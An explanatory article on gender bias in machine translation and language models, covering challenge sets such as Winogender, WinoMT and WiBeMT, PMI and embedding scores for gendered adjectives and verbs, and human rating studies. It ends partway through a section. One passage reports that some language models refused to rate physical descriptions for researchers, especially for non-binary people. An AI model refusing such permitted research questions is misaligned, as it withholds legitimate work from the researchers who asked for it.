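# How gendered adjectives and verbs shift the gender choices of language models and translation systems, and how to test for it

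## When a model has to choose a gender, and what counts as a cue

Machine translation systems and language models often have to choose a gender for a person in a text, and they sometimes choose the wrong one even when the text makes the gender clear. In the English sentence "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the procedure", "her" refers to the doctor, so the doctor is a woman, while the nurse's gender is not stated. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) gives a machine translation of this sentence into Spanish: "El doctor le pidió a la enfermera que le ayudara con el procedimiento". The translation makes the doctor a man ("El doctor") and the nurse a woman ("la enfermera"). A correct version would begin "La doctora". The Spanish is fluent, so a reader who doesn't have the English can't tell that the doctor's gender has changed.

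The mistake follows what people expect of doctors and nurses, and systems pick up such expectations from the large amounts of text they learn from. Adjectives and verbs carry gender associations too, as occupations do. When Stanovsky and colleagues put "pretty" or "handsome" in front of the occupation, Google Translate's rate of correct genders changed. This influence is hard to test for because a system can choose the right gender either by using the pronoun or because the surrounding words happen to be associated with that gender.

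### Why English can leave gender open and Spanish cannot

Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, sort languages into three groups by how much gender they mark. Genderless languages such as Finnish and Turkish mark it only in a few words, such as those for "sister" and "brother". Notional gender languages such as English and Danish also have gendered pronouns. In grammatical gender languages such as Spanish and Arabic, every noun belongs to a gender class, and other words in the sentence have to agree with it. "He is a good friend" and "She is a good friend" are therefore the same sentence in Turkish, "O iyi bir arkadaş". In Spanish they are "Él es un buen amigo" and "Ella es una buena amiga", which differ in four of their five words.

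A translator from English into Spanish, German or Italian must often choose a gender that the English does not state. The choice usually arises with occupation nouns, but it also arises with other words that must agree in gender. *ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026), a set of guidelines for annotating gender in translations, gives the example "I am happy", which is "contento" in Italian if a man is speaking and "contenta" if a woman is. Some Italian adjectives have a single form for both, so not every sentence requires a choice. When one does, human translators don't know the answer either. Daphne du Maurier never states the gender of the cook in *Rebecca*, so the novel's translators into five languages with grammatical gender had to make the cook a man or a woman.

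A language model faces the same choice when it writes in English. It predicts each word from the words before it, and the next word after "The doctor put down the phone because" may well be a pronoun. Translating from a genderless language raises the same problem. The Finnish pronoun "hän" covers both "he" and "she", but *A decade of gender bias in machine translation* (Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues, 2025) reports that in February 2025 both DeepL and Google Translate turned two Finnish sentences with "hän" into "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." In English, the singular "they" can avoid the choice. Standard Spanish has no equally established form, although some speakers now use new endings, as in "amigue".

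### Words that state a gender and words that only suggest one

An explicit gender word, such as "she", "he", "mother" or "brother", states a person's gender. It helps only if the system connects it to the right person. This connection is called coreference, the relation between two expressions that refer to the same person, such as "the doctor" and "her". A system can translate the gender word correctly and still miss the connection. Stanovsky and colleagues give the example of a sentence about a janitor who dislikes the baker "because she always messes up the kitchen", where "she" is the baker. Google Translate's Spanish version correctly uses "ella" for "she" but translates "the baker" as "el panadero", a male baker. The same error can occur when the gender word is a noun. *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models* (Vanmassenhove, 2024) gives the example "my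 husband is a kindergarten teacher", for which Google Translate produced the Dutch "kleuterjuf", a word for a female teacher.

A statistical cue is a word that carries no gender but occurs more often near words for one gender, such as "bubbly" near words for women or "grizzled" near words for men. Vanmassenhove lists short Hungarian sentences that differ only in the adjective or verb. Hungarian uses the same pronoun for men and women, so the translation system has to choose a gender in English. Google Translate chose "she" for "is beautiful", "sews" and "cooks", and "he" for "is clever", "reads" and "is researching", though none of these translations is wrong on its own.

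One sentence in four versions shows how the two kinds of word combine.

| Sentence | Word that matters | Which way it leans | Gender stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor was reading in the office. | doctor (occupation) | towards men | none |
| The pretty doctor was reading in the office. | pretty (adjective) | towards women | none |
| The pretty doctor was sewing in the office. | sewing (verb) | towards women | none |
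| The pretty doctor was sewing in his own office. | his (pronoun) | settles it | man |

The first three sentences are gender-ambiguous, meaning they leave the person's gender open, so a Spanish translator may write "el doctor" or "la doctora". The last is unambiguous, and only "el doctor" is correct. If a system writes "la doctora" there, the adjective and verb have outweighed the pronoun. If it writes "el doctor", we can't tell whether it used "his" or just followed the association of "doctor" with men. Changing "his" to "her" does not solve this by itself, because "la doctora" is then correct, but "pretty" and "sewing" would have led to it without the pronoun.

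Whether a text settles a person's gender or leaves it open is partly for researchers to decide. "The professor helped the kid" is ambiguous on its own, but the surrounding paragraph may make the genders clear. Of the 133 papers that Savoldi and colleagues reviewed in 2025, 118 worked on single sentences. Names are harder to classify. Rescigno and colleagues generally treat a proper name as leaving gender open, because naming customs vary and a name need not match a person's pronouns, while other researchers count names as gendered.

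Systems also have a masculine default, which is easy to confuse with stereotype. It is the tendency to choose the masculine form when nothing, or too little, points the other way. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) measured it by replacing "he" and "she" with "they" in English test sentences and having three mid-sized open language models translate them into Italian. Among the occupation nouns whose gender its software could detect, between 75 and 86 percent were masculine. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) found the same tendency in all fifteen systems it tested on translation out of Basque, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google Translate. Although women make up 96.5 percent of housekeepers in the Basque Country, the systems produced masculine forms of the word about 24 times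 as often as the men's share of the job would predict. Nurse was the only occupation that several systems consistently put mostly in the feminine.

A masculine form is not a mistranslation when the source sentence is ambiguous. Spanish and French grammar treat the masculine as the general form, which Murillo and colleagues count among the causes of masculine translations. This default complicates testing because a male doctor in the output may come from the default or from a stereotype, and the output alone is not enough to tell which. Housekeepers are more informative because the stereotype favors the feminine while the default favors the masculine. In an example that Manna and colleagues obtained from ChatGPT in September 2025, a housekeeper referred to as "he" in English became "la governante", a woman. The job's association with women can explain that result, but the masculine default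 cannot. In their companion example, a farmer referred to as "she" became "il contadino", a man, which either the stereotype or the default could explain.

Wrong choices can harm people by misgendering them, that is, referring to them with gendered language that does not match who they are. They can also show women only in the roles where people expect them. Savoldi and colleagues cite translations in which the Italian "professoressa" becomes a teacher and the "professore" a professor. Wrong choices also create extra work. In *What the Harm?*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) had 88 people correct output from Google Translate, and correcting it into the feminine took on average about twice as long as into the masculine. Where the English stated the gender, the gap shrank to 36 percent.

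### Winogender, WinoBias and WinoMT

Much of the later testing builds on two challenge sets of English sentences from 2018 and a third that combines them. Researchers build challenge sets to test one specific ability or weakness of a system. All three sets use an older pattern in which a short sentence mentions two people and then uses a pronoun, and the reader has to work out which person the pronoun refers to.

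To build Winogender, Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, wrote two sentence templates for each of 60 occupations. In both templates for "paramedic", a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger. One ends with "even though she knew it was too late", where "she" is the paramedic, and the other with "even though she was already dead", where "she" is the passenger. Each template appears with "she", "he" and "they", and the second person is either given a specific role ("the passenger") or called "someone", which makes 720 sentences in total. Swapping "she" for "he" never changes the right answer, so a system that changes its answer has responded to gender.

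Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) worked independently and put two occupations into each sentence instead of one. The two papers share the main title *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. For their test set, WinoBias, Zhao's team drew 40 occupations from US labour statistics, from carpenters, of whom 2 percent were women, to secretaries, at 95 percent. A sentence is stereotypical if its pronoun refers to an occupation in which that gender is the majority, and anti-stereotypical if that gender is the minority. The dividing line is one half, so "editor", at 52 percent, counts as a women's occupation and "salesperson", at 48 percent, as a men's. Every sentence has a masculine and a feminine version. Half of the sentences require knowledge of the world, as the paramedic sentences do. In the other half grammar is enough, as it is for the doctor and the nurse: if the nurse were the one being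 helped, English would need "herself".

WinoMT combines WinoBias and Winogender into one test set for translation. Stanovsky and colleagues count 3,168 sentences in WinoBias (the WinoBias paper gives 3,160), which with Winogender's 720 makes 3,888. Of these, 1,822 have a masculine pronoun, 1,826 a feminine one and 240 "they". The set needs no reference translations, because the pronoun determines which gender the translated occupation noun should have. Researchers still use it in 2026. The Basque study also started from WinoMT, but the pronouns disappeared in translation, so many pairs of sentences became identical. The 1,827 sentences that remained don't indicate the gender of the people with the occupations.

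People find these sentences easy. Rudinger and colleagues had ten online workers judge each Winogender sentence, and 94.9 percent of the 7,200 answers matched the intended one. The majority answer was correct for 718 of the 720 sentences, and both exceptions contained "they". Stanovsky and colleagues quote "roughly 95%" for both Winogender and WinoBias, but the WinoBias paper reports no comparable check, so the figure applies only to Winogender.

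The coreference systems of 2018, which link pronouns to people, did much worse. Rudinger and colleagues compared pairs of sentences that differed only in "he" and "she". A rule-based system resolved 68 percent of the pairs differently, a statistical one 28 percent and a neural one 13 percent. On WinoBias, Zhao and colleagues found an average gap of 21.1 points between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences on the F1 score, which runs to 100 and combines how many links a system finds with how many of them are right.

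*WinoPron* (Gautam, Steuer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the largest version of FLAN-T5, a general language model, scored 97.5 on Winogender. The paper also identifies flaws in Winogender. The set contained typing errors and template pairs that should have been parallel up to the pronoun but were not, and only 4 of its 120 templates used the object forms "him", "her" and "them". On a corrected and enlarged version of the set, the model scored 88.8. Most of the drop came from object forms, which it got right 79 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for subject forms such as "he" and "she". A near-perfect score on Winogender therefore partly measures performance on the easiest kind of pronoun. Both teams of 2018 had similarly warned that a good result on their sentences does not show that a system is free of bias, although a bad result does show that it is biased.

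"Stereotypical" can refer to a word's gender share in text or in the workforce, and the two can differ widely. In the US statistics that Rudinger and colleagues used, 38.5 percent of managers were women, but in a large count of nouns in web news, only about 5 percent of the mentions of "manager" were female. The three coreference systems, which had access to that count, treated none of the managers as women. Systems pick up the share in text. For occupations, a tester can compare it with the share in the workforce, but no employment table exists for "pretty" or "sewing", so their gender leanings have to be measured from text alone.

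## Measuring which adjectives and verbs go with women or men in a corpus

The simplest way to measure the gender leaning of an adjective or verb, such as "grizzled", is to count how often it occurs near "he" and near "she" in a large collection of text, or corpus. Raw counts mislead because most corpora mention men more often than women. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues, 2023) reports that "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times in the English Wikipedia of April 2021. A word with no gender leaning would therefore occur near "he" more than three times as often as near "she" there.

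A gender score corrects for this difference. Researchers compute it from counts of nearby words, from word embeddings, or from the grammatical links between words.

### Counting words near "she" and "he"

The counting method uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(w, g) = log [ p(w, g) / ( p(w) × p(g) ) ]

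Here w is the adjective or verb and g is a gender word such as "she". The term p(w, g) is the probability of finding both in the same short stretch of text, and p(w) and p(g) are the probabilities of finding each of them at all. A PMI of zero means the two words appear together as often as chance predicts.

In *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-Related Language?*, Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024) took these counts from the Pile, a public corpus that developers have used to train language models. They moved a window of ten words across the whole corpus and counted which words fell into the same window. Their gender score is the difference between two PMI values:

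δ(w) = PMI(w, "she") − PMI(w, "he")

A positive δ means that the word leans towards women, and a negative δ means that it leans towards men. The word's own frequency, p(w), appears in both PMI values and cancels out. *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts* (Valentini, Rosati and colleagues, 2021) shows that δ is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of finding the word near "she" to the probability of finding it near "he".

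Suppose that "she" occurs in 1,000,000 windows and "he" in 2,000,000, and that an adjective shares a window with "she" 300 times and with "he" 100 times. The adjective occurs in 0.03 percent of the "she" windows and 0.005 percent of the "he" windows. The first figure is six times the second, so δ is ln 6, or about 1.79. The raw counts differ only by a factor of 3, but there are twice as many "he" windows. A word that occurred 100 times with each pronoun would still be more strongly associated with women, with a δ of ln 2, or about 0.69.

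Real scores are often smaller. Valentini and colleagues (2021) used eight gender words on each side and found a score of 1.32 for "nurse" in the 2014 English Wikipedia, so "nurse" was 3.7 times as likely to appear near the feminine words as near the masculine ones. Belem and colleagues needed words with no gender leaning to build sentences free of gendered language, and they accepted scores between −0.263 and 0.263. That range includes "time", "good" and "work". Words such as "livable" and "dormitory" are at its feminine edge, and "motivational" and "decision" are at its masculine edge. Scores depend on the base of the logarithm. A score of 0.263 is a factor of 1.3 in natural logarithms but 1.8 in base ten, so a tester who uses another study's cutoff has to use the same base.

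Small counts make δ unreliable. The 2021 paper gives an approximate 95 percent confidence interval of δ ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b), where a and b are how many times the word occurs with feminine and masculine words. With counts of 300 and 100, the interval is 1.79 ± 0.23, so the true ratio is probably between about 4.8 and 7.5. With counts of 3 and 1, the score is still 1.79, but the interval runs from about −0.5 to 4.1, so the word may not be associated with women.

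If a word never occurs near one of the pronouns, δ is undefined, because zero has no logarithm. In the Pile, only 42 percent of words occur at least once near both pronouns, while 66 percent occur near "he" and 44 percent near "she". (Some of the surplus for "he" may come from stray Spanish text, where "he" means "I have".) Valentini and colleagues (2023) add a small constant, 0.01, so that every word gets a score. In the invented corpus above, a word that occurred once near "he" and never near "she" would then score about −3.9, more than twice as far from zero as the adjective with 400 occurrences. They also leave out words that occur fewer than 100 times in the corpus, which removes the worst of these cases.

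The choice of gender words can reverse a ranking. When Belem and colleagues replaced "she" and "he" with other pairs, the ranking from "aunt" and "uncle" conflicted with those from most of the other pairs, and the ranking from "wife" and "husband" conflicted with several. The conflict for "wife" and "husband" probably arises because a text that mentions a husband is often about his wife, so the words near "husband" often describe a woman. Pronouns also cover more of the vocabulary, with "she" and "he" producing scores for about 55,000 words and "aunt" and "uncle" for about 5,000.

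A more basic weakness is that a window includes words that describe other people in the sentence. In "She thanked the grizzled captain", "grizzled" counts towards women, although the captain may well be a man. The window also picks up adjectives that don't describe anyone. *Fair Play in the Newsroom* (Fair Play, 2025) lists the adjectives that occur most often with pronouns in German news. "Letzten" ("last") comes first for both "she" and "he", and forms of "Russian" and "German" rank high on both lists. Only "young", which is in the top ten for women but not for men, looks like a difference in how journalists describe people.

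### Word embeddings and the WiBeMT word list

Counting works only if the word and the pronoun occur together, whereas word embeddings can also use indirect evidence. An embedding turns each word into a vector, a list of often 300 numbers, and a program adjusts these numbers until words from similar contexts have similar vectors. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. The gender score is again a difference:

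score(w) = average similarity of w to feminine words − average similarity of w to masculine words

A word can therefore come out as feminine because it occurs in the same kinds of sentences as "she" and "woman", even if it rarely occurs beside them. This helps when writers don't state a gender because they expect readers to assume it. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", presumably because writers mention a nurse's gender mainly when the nurse is a man. "Nurse" was still closer to the feminine side in their embedding. However, nobody can trace such a score back to particular sentences, as one can with a count.

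*Extending Challenge Sets to Uncover Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Troles and Schmid, 2021) uses embeddings to choose the adjectives and verbs for WiBeMT, a challenge set of 70,686 English sentences for translation into German. The set adds the adjectives to WinoBias sentences and builds new sentences around the verbs. Troles and Schmid chose the words in five steps.

1. They collected 3,250 verbs from a website with teaching materials for primary schools, and several thousand adjectives from the same site and an earlier study. (The paper gives the number of adjectives once as 4,889 and once as 5,441.)
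2. They took four ready-made embeddings, two from the GloVe family and two from fastText, whose source texts ranged from about 6 billion to 840 billion words.
3. In each embedding they scored every word twice, once against "she" and "he" alone and once against Bolukbasi's longer list of 95 feminine and 108 masculine words, which includes "mother", "uncle" and "menopause". This produced eight scores per word.
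4. They rescaled each set of scores to run from −1 to 1, so that no embedding would outweigh the others, and added the eight together. The published totals also lie between −1 and 1, which suggests that they averaged or rescaled the sum as well.
5. They ranked the 3,210 verbs and 4,762 adjectives for which the embeddings had vectors, and worked inwards from both ends of each ranking, picking usable words by hand.

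Troles and Schmid subtract the feminine similarity from the masculine one, so their signs are the reverse of δ and negative scores are feminine.

| | Words kept (in alphabetical order) | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Feminine verbs | accessorize, allure, bake, crochet, dance, embroider, flirt, giggle, gossip, kiss, knit, marry, milk, primp, seduce, sew, shower, shriek, twirl, undress, wed | −0.772 to −0.233 |
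| Masculine verbs | appoint, apprehend, boast, brawl, build, chuck, draft, fool, gamble, overthrow, preach, reckon, regard, resign, retire, rev, sanction, succeed, swagger, tackle, trade | 0.445 to 0.733 |
| Feminine adjectives | alluring, blonde, brunette, bubbly, lovely, married, perky, sassy, saucy, vivacious | −0.600 to −0.205 |
| Masculine adjectives | affable, arrogant, debonair, eminent, grizzled, jovial, rascally, shifty, suave, wiry | 0.480 to 0.654 |

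The two researchers removed many high-scoring words by hand. A verb had to fit a sentence in which a person actively does something. An adjective had to make sense before an occupation, which ruled out "satin", "luminous" and "topographical". They also rejected "philosophical" for this reason, although it could describe a person in an occupation, such as a plumber. They dropped "pregnant" because it applies only to people with a uterus.

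Some of the words that stayed are doubtful cues. These embeddings have one vector per spelling, regardless of meaning. "Milk", "draft", "tackle", "trade" and "shower" are nouns as well as verbs, and the vector for "milk" probably reflects its use in text about food and babies more than its use as a verb. "Blonde" and "brunette" are also doubtful, because they are feminine forms borrowed from French. Many writers keep "blond" for men, so the spelling itself is almost an explicit gender marker.

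To check their method, Troles and Schmid applied it to occupations and found that the scores correlated strongly with the share of women in each job. In a similar check, Valentini and colleagues (2021) found that PMI did about as well as embeddings. When they compared scores from Wikipedia with US employment figures, the correlation was 0.71 for each of two kinds of embedding and 0.69 for PMI. The PMI correlation rose to 0.79 when they gave less weight to occupations with uncertain scores. Embedding scores can't be adjusted this way because they come without a margin of error. Both checks covered only occupations, not adjectives or verbs.

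Embedding scores also depend on how common a word is. Valentini and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of embedding, GloVe and skip-gram, on Wikipedia and found that very frequent words tended to score as masculine in both. They then randomly shuffled all the words in the corpus five times, which kept each word's frequency but removed its context, and with it any real association with gender. The frequent words still scored as masculine. PMI scores on the shuffled text showed only a slight masculine skew, which was about the same for rare and common words.

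This result casts doubt on a well-known finding in *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings* (Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) that 77 percent of the 1,000 most frequent English words lean towards men in embeddings. The paper treats this as direct evidence of a masculine default in everyday language, but some of the 77 percent may come from the method, since GloVe was one of the two embeddings used. The WiBeMT verbs may contain the same error. The masculine list includes everyday verbs such as "build", "trade" and "succeed", while "crochet", "primp" and "embroider" on the feminine list are much rarer. The adjectives don't show this pattern, since the masculine list includes rare words such as "rascally" and "debonair".

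### Counting only the words that describe a person

A parser, a program that works out which words in a sentence depend on which, can match adjectives and verbs to their nouns. *Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling* (Hoyle, Wolf-Sonkin and colleagues, 2019) used 3.5 million digitized books, about 11 billion words, that earlier researchers had parsed. The study extracted about 37 million noun-adjective pairs, 41 million subject-verb pairs and 14 million verb-object pairs. It kept only nouns and pronouns that state a gender, such as "girl", "uncle", "waitress" and "he". In "She thanked the grizzled captain", this method links "she" to "thanked" and "grizzled" to "captain". Because "captain" states no gender, "grizzled" isn't counted for women or men.

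Their statistical model starts from how common a word is overall and adds a deviation for the gender of the noun:

p(word | gender) ∝ exp( m(word) + η(word, gender) )

The term m is the log of the word's general frequency, and η measures how much the noun's gender raises or lowers it. Hoyle and colleagues prove that if the model contains only these two terms, ranking words by η gives the same order as ranking them by PMI. Such a model fits the observed frequencies exactly, so η equals the PMI, log [ p(word | gender) / p(word) ], apart from a constant.

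The full model improves on plain PMI for choosing test words in three ways. It includes the noun itself and whether it is singular or plural, so it can separate words that go with men in general from words that go with "man", which accounts for 39.9 million of the 62.7 million masculine nouns. A penalty pulls deviations towards zero, which guards against high scores based on only a handful of occurrences. The model also uses a sentiment dictionary to estimate separately how strongly a word goes with each gender in a positive, negative or neutral sense.

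Among positive adjectives, "pretty", "beautiful", "lovely" and "chaste" ranked high for women, and "brave", "rational", "loyal" and "mighty" for men. As subjects of verbs, women in these books smile, kiss, dance, marry and weep, and men succeed, protect, fight and murder. Several of these words are also on the WiBeMT list, including "lovely", "dance", "kiss" and "marry" for women and "succeed" for men, although the two teams used different methods and texts. Adjectives for women were more often about the body and emotions than adjectives for men. Verbs differed less. Women were more often the subjects of verbs about the body, but the kinds of verbs that took women and men as objects did not differ significantly.

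The scores agreed moderately with older human ratings of adjectives, with a correlation of 0.59 for one set of 63 words and 0.33 for another of 300. One cause of disagreement is that writers describe some things more often than others. For example, the raters considered "effeminate" highly feminine, but in the books it describes only men.

Pairing words by grammar also produces errors. "Maternal" ranks among the strongest *masculine* adjectives, probably because of the phrase "maternal uncle". The list of gendered nouns also misses people whose gender appears elsewhere in the text. If a novel introduces "the pretty doctor" and calls her "she" a sentence later, "pretty" isn't counted, because linking "doctor" to "she" requires coreference resolution. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) uses a language model to attempt this step. The model extracts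 descriptions such as "a narrow jaw" from books, with instructions to label the person's gender only where the text gives solid evidence and otherwise to answer "unknown". This captures more descriptions, but the measurement then depends on the model's ability to connect people with pronouns, which tests of gender bias often examine.

### Why zero is not always neutral

On many scales, a score of zero does not mean that a word is neutral. WiBeMT, for example, rescales raw scores so that the most feminine word gets −1 and the most masculine gets 1. If the raw scores in one embedding run from −0.30 to 0.10, a word that is equally similar to "she" and "he" has a raw score of zero but a rescaled score of 0.5.

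The median WiBeMT score was 0.189 for adjectives and 0.151 for verbs, both on the masculine side of zero. The ten chosen masculine adjectives seem at least as extreme as the ten feminine ones when measured from zero, but they lie only 0.29 to 0.47 from the median adjective, while the feminine ones lie 0.39 to 0.79 from it. The verbs show the same imbalance. If the feminine words have a larger effect on translations, part of the difference may be due to the choice of words.

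The midpoint also varies by part of speech. Guilbeault and Desikan (2026), in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, measured gender associations in twelve language models, from older embeddings to current generative models. Verbs leaned towards men in all twelve, by 0.18 standard deviations on average, while adjectives as a group did not. A verb with an average score for verbs is therefore slightly masculine compared with the vocabulary as a whole, so testers should compare words only within the same part of speech.

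They also found that abstract words tend to be associated with men and concrete words with women. Among words for acts of communication, "crying" and "whisper" were at the feminine end and "justify" and "vindicate" at the masculine end. The WiBeMT verbs show a similar pattern, with knitting, kissing and shrieking on the feminine list and sanctioning, appointing and succeeding on the masculine list. An experiment that compares the two lists therefore also compares concrete verbs with abstract ones. The correlation is weak for single words, at −0.085 on average, but a list drawn from the extremes can magnify it.

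An adjective can have a gender association even when its measured association with gender words is truly zero. Dawkins (2021), in *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection*, measured 32 feminine adjectives from Hoyle's results, such as "beautiful" and "hysterical", in GloVe. She then applied a method that removes the direct association with gender words. The adjectives' average association score with words such as "she" and "man" fell from 0.069 to zero, but their score with women's and men's occupations, such as "nurse" and "doctor", fell only from 0.064 to 0.047. A system could therefore still connect "beautiful" with the nurse rather than the doctor, even if "beautiful" had no direct link to "she".

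### Meaning, topic and stereotype

A word can score high for one gender because of its meaning or because of a stereotype, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two. "Pregnant" almost always describes women because of what it means, so a translation system that makes a pregnant doctor a woman is using information in the sentence. Nothing in the meaning of "brilliant" limits it to men, but Hoyle and colleagues cite research showing that people describe female professors as brilliant less often than male ones. Testing whether a system follows a stereotype requires words of this second kind.

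Many high scores come from the subject matter of the corpus. *First Women, Second Sex* (First Women, 2015) applied PMI to Wikipedia biographies and found that the words most typical of men concerned sports, especially football, while those most typical of women concerned the arts, family and gender itself. Athletes are the largest group in that data, so the football words partly reflect who gets an article rather than how writers describe men and women with the same job. Counting by grammatical relation does not remove this effect. In Hoyle's results, "feudal", "Frankish" and "Merovingian" are strongly masculine adjectives, evidently because the books include a lot of history about kings.

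When a word and its opposite are both associated with women, the association comes from the topic rather than from either word's meaning. "Pretty" and "ugly" are both among the most feminine adjectives in the books, with nearly equal scores. "Unmarried" is also strongly feminine there, and WiBeMT lists "married" as feminine. Writers mention looks and marital status more often when they write about women. A tester can still use such words as statistical cues, because a system may have learned the association, but such words do not test a belief about what women are like.

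### When the measured corpus is not the training corpus

A gender score describes the corpus it was computed from, but the system being tested was usually trained on different text. Troles and Schmid could use their scores only as a proxy for the associations in the training data of the systems they tested, because Google, Microsoft and DeepL had not disclosed that data. Belem and colleagues computed their scores from the Pile, which was also the training data for some of the models they tested, such as Pythia. For others, such as Llama 2 and Mistral, they argued that the Pile is large and varied enough to approximate the training data. That is more plausible for a common word like "pretty" than for "rascally", whose score may depend on a few kinds of books.

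With a fully open model, researchers can examine the training data directly instead of guessing what it contains. The developers of OLMo 3 released its training data, so *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) could count how often 15 occupations went with men and with women in the examples used for fine-tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Researchers could count adjectives and verbs the same way.

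A model may not reproduce even the gender counts in its own training data. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) compared the genders speech translation models used for each term with how often that term was masculine or feminine in their training corpus. When one of the models produced a masculine form in Spanish, the masculine form was also the more common one for that term in the corpus in 221 of 243 cases, which is unsurprising because the corpus is mostly masculine. Across both genders, none of the models closely followed the counts for individual terms.

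## What human readers infer from the same words

A translator who reads "the bubbly plumber" in an English text, with no pronoun to indicate gender, may well decide that the plumber is a woman. People also infer gender from descriptions, so a model is not necessarily wrong to change its guess when an adjective is added. To judge whether it is wrong, a tester has to know how much the same word changes human readers' guesses, and how much it should change a careful reader's.

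### How people rated 316 physical descriptions

Advice on image captions often recommends describing visible features, such as short hair, instead of calling the person a woman or a man. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (Wan, Lin and Kreiss, September 2026) tests whether such descriptions are neutral. Its dataset, GAPA (Gender Associations of Physical Attributes), contains 316 short phrases. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 supplied 170 phrases like "a chiseled jawline". Another 96 come from six popular novels, including *Twilight* and the first volume of *The Lord of the Rings*. The remaining 50 come from people who looked at pictures of faces and listed the features that made them think of a woman, a man or a non-binary person.

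304 participants in the United States gave 14,706 ratings. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person has the feature. Each participant rated a given phrase for only one gender, so they never compared the genders directly. The researchers asked what "someone" would say because people often know a stereotype without believing it.

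For 53 percent of the phrases, one gender had significantly higher ratings than the others. The other 47 percent may still have small gender differences, because each phrase had only about 16 ratings per gender, too few to detect them. Significant differences were most common, at about 70 percent, among phrases whose ratings for non-binary people fell between those for women and men. Few phrases had their highest rating for non-binary people, the category on which raters agreed least.

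| Source of the phrases | Average rating for women | For men | For non-binary people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models (170) | 4.71 | 4.25 | 4.07 |
| People describing faces (50) | 4.20 | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Novels (96) | 4.24 | 4.38 | 3.76 |
| All | 4.50 | 4.29 | 3.98 |

Women have the highest average overall, but that lead comes entirely from the phrases the language models supplied. In the other two groups, men are slightly ahead.

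The source of the phrases also affects how the ratings for women and men relate to each other. Among the phrases about faces, a high rating for women usually went with a low one for men (a correlation of −0.61), as expected, since the researchers had asked for features that pointed to a gender. Among the phrases from novels, the correlation was +0.27. Some features are probably common in both women and men, and others odd in both, so a phrase can score high for both genders without indicating either. A tester who wants to know how people read a description therefore needs the difference between the two ratings, not just the rating for women.

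These associations match how novelists write. The researchers trained a model to predict the human ratings, and its predictions correlated at 0.76 with ratings it had not seen. When they applied it to character descriptions in 100 works of fiction from before 1923, the descriptions scored higher for the character's own gender than for the other. However, GAPA covers only appearance and has no ratings for "arrogant" or for verbs such as "sew". Participants also read each phrase without a sentence around it.

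### How sixteen language models answered the same question

The researchers put the same question to 16 language models and correlated the answers with the average human ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 came closest, with an average correlation of 0.67 across the three genders, and GPT-OSS-20B was furthest at 0.17. For comparison, the researchers calculated how well a typical participant agreed with the average of all the others. Most models came near this level or exceeded it for women and non-binary people, and did worse for men. GPT-4o, for example, reached 0.74 for women, 0.63 for men and 0.57 for non-binary people, the group on which human raters also disagreed most.

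The models mostly gave ratings between 3 and 5 and seldom gave a 6 or 7, while people used the whole scale. Correlation does not measure this narrower range, because it stays the same if a model halves every difference between its ratings. A system that gives moderate ratings may still produce one-sided translations, because even a slight preference for the feminine form can lead it to write that form every time it has to choose.

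Some models declined to answer, replying, for instance, that non-binary people can have any eye shape, "just like anyone else". Nearly all of these refusals came from Gemini 3 Flash and from open models trained to follow instructions. Before that training, the same open models hardly ever refused. Refusals were much more common for questions about non-binary people than for questions about women or men. Sometimes a model objected to the question and gave a rating of 1, which looks the same in the data as a judgment that the feature is very unlikely.

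### What readers make of whole sentences

Readers disagree a good deal about which words in a sentence suggest a gender. Hackenbuchner, Tezcan and Daems (2025), in *What Triggers my Model?*, used 60 English sentences from real texts, each about one person of unspecified gender, such as a writer or a consumer. For each sentence, 20 annotators had marked any words that influenced their impression of the person's gender. Their agreement was only fair, at 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The marked words overlapped noticeably with those that most affected a translation model's choice between masculine and feminine in German, but this overlap doesn't show whether the words pushed people and the model towards the same gender. Because readers disagree so much, a human benchmark has to be a proportion, such as the share of readers who imagine a woman.

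Readers also make assumptions about gender when a sentence contains no descriptive word. Psychologists have found that people tend to picture men when a text uses masculine nouns for a mixed group. Bartl, Murphy and Leavy (2025) turned a French reading experiment of this kind into a test for language models in *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs*. One sentence introduces a group, such as athletes waiting on some steps, and the next mentions "some of the men" or "some of the women". In Qwen2.5, the largest model in the study, "men" was on average about three times as probable as "women" after a neutral noun, so a feminine adjective would have to offset that difference before "women" became the more likely word.

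Psychologists have compiled lists of personality adjectives since the 1970s. The best known is Sandra Bem's Sex-Role Inventory of 1974, which counts a trait as feminine if student judges considered it more desirable in American society for a woman than for a man. Such a list is useful for choosing test words, but because it is based on desirability, a tester can't infer from it how likely a person described as "gentle" is to be a woman.

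### How far a cue should move the guess

GAPA asks how likely people are to use a description for a woman or for a man. A reader has the opposite problem: the description is there, and the gender is missing. Bayes' rule gets from one to the other:

odds of a woman after the adjective = odds before it × (rate of the adjective for women ÷ rate for men)

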